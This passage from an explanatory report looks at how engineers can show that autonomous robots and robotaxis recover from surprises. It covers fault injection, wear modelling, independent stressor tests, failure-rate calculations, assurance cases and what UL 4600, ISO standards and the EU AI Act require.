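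The two-minute limit will be harder to meet. A car that is waiting for a helper, or stuck behind another robotaxi that is waiting for one, can't leave within two minutes, whatever the penalty. To comply during a power cut, a company would need cars that can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking a helper, or enough spare helpers already on duty when the power fails.

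## The evidence that a system is resilient

The staff who approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026 judged a written plan. To establish that the fleet would recover from its next surprise, they would first have had to decide what to accept as proof, because nobody can test for an event that nobody has thought of. Caldas (2024) writes in *From Chance to Choice*, a doctoral thesis on resilience in software-controlled machines, that verifying resilient behaviour "remains an open challenge". Engineers can still collect indirect evidence by causing failures on purpose, simulating a machine in poor condition, letting outsiders choose the tests, and studying what happens in use.

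### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure and recording how the system responds. Testers can create a physical cause, such as dust, mud or a cloth over the supply robot's lens. They can also produce the effects directly by changing the data inside the robot so that frames arrive late, the picture freezes or a person disappears from the map.

Injecting the effects of faults covers more unlisted events than injecting their causes. A picture might freeze for many reasons, but the planner receives the same frozen picture each time. A sensor's output can also go wrong in only a few general ways. It can be missing, late, stuck, noisy, or plausible but false.

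Plausible but false output is the hardest to test, because there are far too many false maps to try. Injecting effects can also bypass the part that most needs testing. If testers delete a person from the map, they learn what the planner does without that information, but a monitor that reads the camera picture still receives a clean picture and has nothing to detect. To test that monitor, they need a smeared lens or a very good imitation of one.

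Fault injection provides evidence of what happens after a given failure, such as how often the monitor reacts and how long the robot takes to stop. It can't show how often failures occur in use, because the testers decide when to cause them.

### Testing a worn machine and a tired operator

Fault-injection tests often start with a machine in good condition. *Using Degradation Modeling to Identify Fragile Operational Conditions*, a NASA study by Hulse and Irshad, tested the same faults on a machine that was wearing out. The study simulated a remotely piloted rover that had to follow a curved line for about 50 metres and failed if it strayed more than a metre to either side. Over 25 simulated months without maintenance, friction in the drive increased and the rover began to pull to one side. Every four months, Hulse and Irshad ran the rover with no faults and then with drive faults, such as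 a stuck wheel or a loss of power.

At first, the rover completed its mission in about 54 per cent of the fault scenarios. This share began to fall at month 13, but fault-free missions did not begin to fail until month 17. By month 25, the rover completed about half of its fault-free missions but only 2 per cent of those with a fault. An owner who looked only at fault-free missions would not have noticed at month 13 that the rover was becoming less able to survive a fault.

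Hulse and Irshad also varied the operator's experience and stress. In their model, experience grows over months. Stress grows over the working day, and it grows faster for a novice. In the operator's first month, the rover completed 96 per cent of fault-free missions in the first hour of the day and 50 per cent in the ninth. It completed 51 per cent of missions with faults in the first hour and 27 per cent in the ninth.

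Wear is harder to detect from missions without faults than operator fatigue is. As the novice operator tired, the completion rate with faults stayed at just over half the rate without them (51/96 and 27/50), so the decline in missions without faults was a fair guide to the decline in missions with them. With the worn drive, the ratio fell to 2/50, or 0.04, so missions without faults would have greatly understated the rover's fragility. When Hulse and Irshad combined wear, inexperience and stress, the rover was less resilient than the separate analyses had suggested.

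These percentages depend on assumed curves for wear and stress, so they are weak evidence about any real rover. The method is more useful than the numbers. Applying it to the supply robot would mean repeating the lens test with worn tyres, which make odometry less accurate. A simulation can include only the kinds of wear that somebody has modelled, but testers can also test the same faults on a robot that has spent a year on the track.

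### Letting outsiders choose the stressors

A team that designs both the robot and its tests tends to test what it has prepared for. Even when Collins Aerospace demonstrated its taxiing monitors with badly trained networks, its engineers had chosen the weakness themselves. In a stricter test, the designers would freeze the software before an independent team ran the robot through a list of stressors kept secret from them.

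Suppose that the independent team draws 20 stressors at random from a much larger collection and the robot copes with all of them. If p is the share of the collection that would defeat the robot, then at 95 per cent confidence

(1 − p)^20 ≥ 0.05, so p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Up to one stressor in seven could still make the robot fail. To lower that limit to one in 20, the robot would have to cope with 59 stressors without failing.

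The result applies only to the collection, which leaves out whatever the testers failed to imagine and may include things that never happen. It is still better evidence about surprises than a test that the designers wrote. It would also support an objective from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network whose guidance for autonomous systems states that "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". (The club says that its objectives are not yet "proven through use".)

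Each sealed list of stressors works only once, because designers who have seen a failure and repaired it know about the stressor that caused it. The next version of the robot needs a new list, so a buyer who wants a sealed test for every retrained image model will need a large supply of stressors.

### Learning from use

Real surprises arise only when a system is in use, so a company can start with a few closely supervised robots and treat that period as a test before a wider release.

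Engineers can also use the records to estimate roughly how likely the next fallback is to have a cause not yet recorded. They sort the fallbacks by cause, count the causes that have occurred exactly once, and divide by the total number of fallbacks. (Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.) If 200 fallbacks include six causes that occurred only once, the estimate is 3 per cent. The estimate assumes that future operation will resemble past operation, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes. It also leaves out surprises that the monitor missed, which may be the most dangerous.

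Large numbers in operating records can be misleading. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that day is only one observation of how the fleet copes with a power cut. Even if a fleet had recovered well from 12 separate disruptions, its failure rate in similar ones could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Combining the failure rates

These tests and records supply the numbers for the earlier calculation of how often the robot will fail dangerously. Suppose that the learned function fails hazardously once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 95 per cent of these failures, and the fallback succeeds in 98 per cent of the cases that the monitor catches. The share that ends safely is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the residual rate is

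(1/1,000) × (1 − 0.931) = 6.9 in 100,000 hours.

This assumes that whatever defeats the image model does not affect the monitor or the fallback. The earlier example of rain and mud shows why that may be false. If one cause disables all three in 10 per cent of failures, those failures always end badly, and the rate becomes

(1/1,000) × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.069) = 16.2 in 100,000 hours.

Even if the monitor and fallback worked perfectly in all other cases, the rate would still be 10. Raising the monitor's detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent lowers the total from 16.2 to 12.7, while halving the share of common causes lowers it to 11.6. Giving the fallback a sensor that mud does not affect can therefore reduce the total more than buying a better monitor.

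Fallbacks can also cause harm when nothing is wrong, for example if a robot stops suddenly and a cyclist behind runs into it. Suppose one unnecessary fallback in 10,000 causes an accident as serious as the failures above.

| Case | Dangerous events in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| No monitor or fallback | 100 |
| Monitor and fallback, with no common cause | 6.9 |
| One cause disables everything in 10 per cent of failures | 16.2 |
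| The same, with one unnecessary fallback every ten hours | 17.2 |
| The same, with 36 unnecessary fallbacks an hour | 376 |

The monitor in the earlier example, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would cause thirty-six unnecessary fallbacks an hour. At that rate, the robot would be far safer without the monitor. At about eight an hour, the robot would be equally safe with or without it.

The 10 per cent for common causes is the hardest number to support. Fault injection usually breaks one thing at a time, so it can't be used to estimate this figure. Operating records give an imprecise estimate. If 3 of 30 recorded failures also disabled the monitor and the fallback, the true share could be from about 2 to 27 per cent, which puts the residual rate between about 9 and 32 in 100,000 hours. At one failure in 1,000 hours, 100 robots running day and night would take nearly two weeks to record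 30 failures.

### An assurance case for the supply robot

An assurance case sets out how such evidence supports a decision. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes it as a claim about some property of a system, together with arguments and evidence for that claim. The supply robot's main claim might be that losing usable vision, from any cause, leads to no more than 20 dangerous failures in 100,000 hours, and that the robot returns to work once someone has cleaned its lens. (This limit is lenient. One dangerous failure in a million hours, the earlier target, would be 200 times stricter.)

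| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the monitor catches at least 95 per cent of losses of usable vision | Trials with dust, mud, spray and cloth, then stressors from a sealed list | A thin smear that the image model confidently labels as track |
| Timing: within ten seconds, the robot is moving safely at reduced speed or standing clear | Timed trials with a full load, downhill, while the computer is busy | A software update that slows the monitor |
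| Fallback: in 98 per cent of detected cases, the robot reaches a safe stop | Odometry runs on wet and dry ground with new and worn tyres, and a proof for the braking software | A person whom the ultrasonic sensor fails to detect |
| Recovery: the robot resumes normal speed within a minute of cleaning, and never with a dirty lens | Trials that run from covering the lens to normal driving, including several faults in a row | A camera that agrees with the wheels at low speed but not at full speed |
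| Independence: at most 10 per cent of losses also disable the monitor and the fallback | Field records, and trials in rain and mud | A storm worse than any in the records |

The claims about detection, fallback and independence give the rate of 16.2, as long as the image model fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. The claim about timing supports the 98 per cent figure, because a fallback that starts late is less likely to succeed. The claim about recovery doesn't affect the failure rate, but without it a robot that stopped permanently would satisfy the case.

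The people who write an assurance case usually want the robot to pass, so the right-hand column lists things an outside assessor can try. The claims don't depend on the cause of impaired vision, so the case covers a spider's web as well as dust. It doesn't cover an event that leaves vision intact but breaks something else, such as a flood that washes away part of the track.

### Keeping the case up to date

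An assurance case can become false while the robot is in use. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes how DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aimed to deal with this. Engineers build the case on conditional evidence from development, then replace that evidence with values measured on the actual system as its surroundings change.

If a dry summer raised the image model's failure rate from one to three in 1,000 hours, for example, the supply robot's residual rate would rise to about 49 in 100,000 hours. This would make the main claim false, even though the monitor and fallback still worked as well as promised. An updated case would show this, and the operator could keep the robots indoors on the dustiest days until engineers had improved the model.

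UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires checks of this kind. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that companies must use measurements called safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check that a safety case (an assurance case about safety) is still valid, and must act on any violation. They find that the reasons why an indicator contributes to safety often remain unstated. They also propose "meta-SPIs", which check whether the indicators work as expected.

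A drop in a supply robot's fallbacks per 100 hours may mean that the track is less dusty, or that the monitor has stopped detecting dust. To tell which, the owner could count the dirty lenses that technicians find on robots that raised no alarm.

Retraining the image model also invalidates some of the evidence. If each test result in the case lists the parts and versions it depends on, engineers can immediately identify which results no longer count. They should repeat those tests before releasing the new model, because the main claim lacks support until they do.

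In *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems*, Campean, Kabir and colleagues (2021) propose that a machine certify its own resilience before each mission, based on its current condition and the conditions it expects, and update the certificates during the mission. They consider long-term assurance much harder than assurance for a single event. For example, a car might be able to assure its users that it will get across a level crossing, but a family that relies on it for the school run needs to know that it will work all year.

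The supply robot's certificate might allow 20 metres of travel by odometry with new tyres and only 10 with worn ones. This would address the problem that Hulse and Irshad found, since the limit would tighten before ordinary deliveries began to fail. But its developers have not yet validated the concept. It also relies on machine learning to diagnose the machine's condition, so the diagnostic software would need its own assurance case.

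### Resilience contracts

Madni, Erwin and Sievers (2020), in *Constructing Models for Systems Resilience*, tried to write adaptation into the specification itself. Engineers can prove that a design satisfies an ordinary contract, but such a contract promises nothing when its assumption is false. In the resilience contracts mentioned earlier, a belief replaces the assumption and a reward replaces the guarantee. The belief assigns a probability to each state that the system could be in. The software chooses actions to maximise

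E[Σ γ^t r_t],

which is the expected total of the rewards r_t over time. The factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Engineers begin with the states they know and add hidden states with very small probabilities. In operation, the software compares the model's predictions with what happens and adjusts the probabilities. If an observation fits none of the states, the software can add a new state. In the example from Madni and colleagues, a drone returns to base when its battery voltage drops below one threshold and lands when the voltage drops below a lower one. Hidden states represent conditions that match none of the known battery states, and one of them reports "Unknown".

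Letting the drone's list of possible problems grow while its list of actions stays fixed is a promising way to combine verification with adaptation. Because the actions are fixed, engineers can test each one before release. They can also use the model to calculate how likely the drone is to fail from its present state. But each new state changes the model they verified.

The drone's rules also ignore much of the information in the belief, because they act only on the most probable state. In the earlier calculation, one disagreement between the supply robot's camera and its wheels raised the probability of a blocked lens to 0.27. A rule that considers only the most probable state would treat the lens as clear and drive on. Suppose, however, that driving on earns 1 if the lens is clear and −10 if it is blocked, while slowing down earns 0.5 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked. The expected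 rewards are

- driving on: 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−10) = −1.97
- slowing down: 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0 ≈ 0.37

The robot should therefore slow down, which follows from the general formula but not from rules like the drone's. Madni and colleagues call the contract an effective means of verification but report no experiment with it.

### What standards and law require

The main standards and laws for these machines all address what happens outside normal conditions, but none sets a minimum level of resilience.

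| Document | What it requires for abnormal conditions | Who sets the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | A safety case that considers exceptional conditions, with indicators that check it in operation | The author of the safety case |
| ISO 21448 (2022), for road vehicles | A search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | The manufacturer |
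| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), for AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for learned components, an assurance argument, and monitoring after release | The manufacturer |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning (2024) | Monitoring of whether the system stays within its stated operating conditions, and measures to reduce the remaining risk | Existing aviation rules, for failures but not for recovery |
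| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Nobody so far |

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, first appeared in April 2020. The third edition, which added self-driving lorries, came out in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard sets no pass-or-fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, so whoever writes the case decides what the word means.

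*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that a draft of ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* required manufacturers to support claims about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but did not prescribe the tests. The scope of the 2023 standard also includes what people contribute through maintenance, so a safety case could include lens cleaning by a technician.

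ISO 21448 covers hazards in vehicles where nothing has broken, such as a dusty lens. Manufacturers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. They set their own validation targets, such as a distance to drive without a particular kind of event. Such a target limits how often harm occurs but doesn't measure how well a vehicle recovers. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to learned components.

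European aviation comes closest to setting a fixed number. Its rules require catastrophic failures in large aeroplanes to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, but this too is a limit on failure. The EU aviation safety agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only systems that assist people or work with them, so it leaves out aircraft that fly with no human oversight.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment (European Commission, *Article 15*). Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare a recovery time or any other measure of resilience. The Act's explanatory text gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts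 operation outside set boundaries (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 75*). A delivery robot that stopped for every cloud of dust would fit that example even if it completed few deliveries.

In 2026, the European Union postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the products that Annex I covers. The same amendment moved machinery, such as the supply robot, into a group of products to which Article 15 does not apply directly. This group also includes cars and aircraft. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements into account.

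Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. As of October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). Manufacturers that follow a harmonised standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the law, but no such standard yet covers "as resilient as possible". For now, a buyer who wants the supply robot to recover within a certain time has to write that time into the contract.
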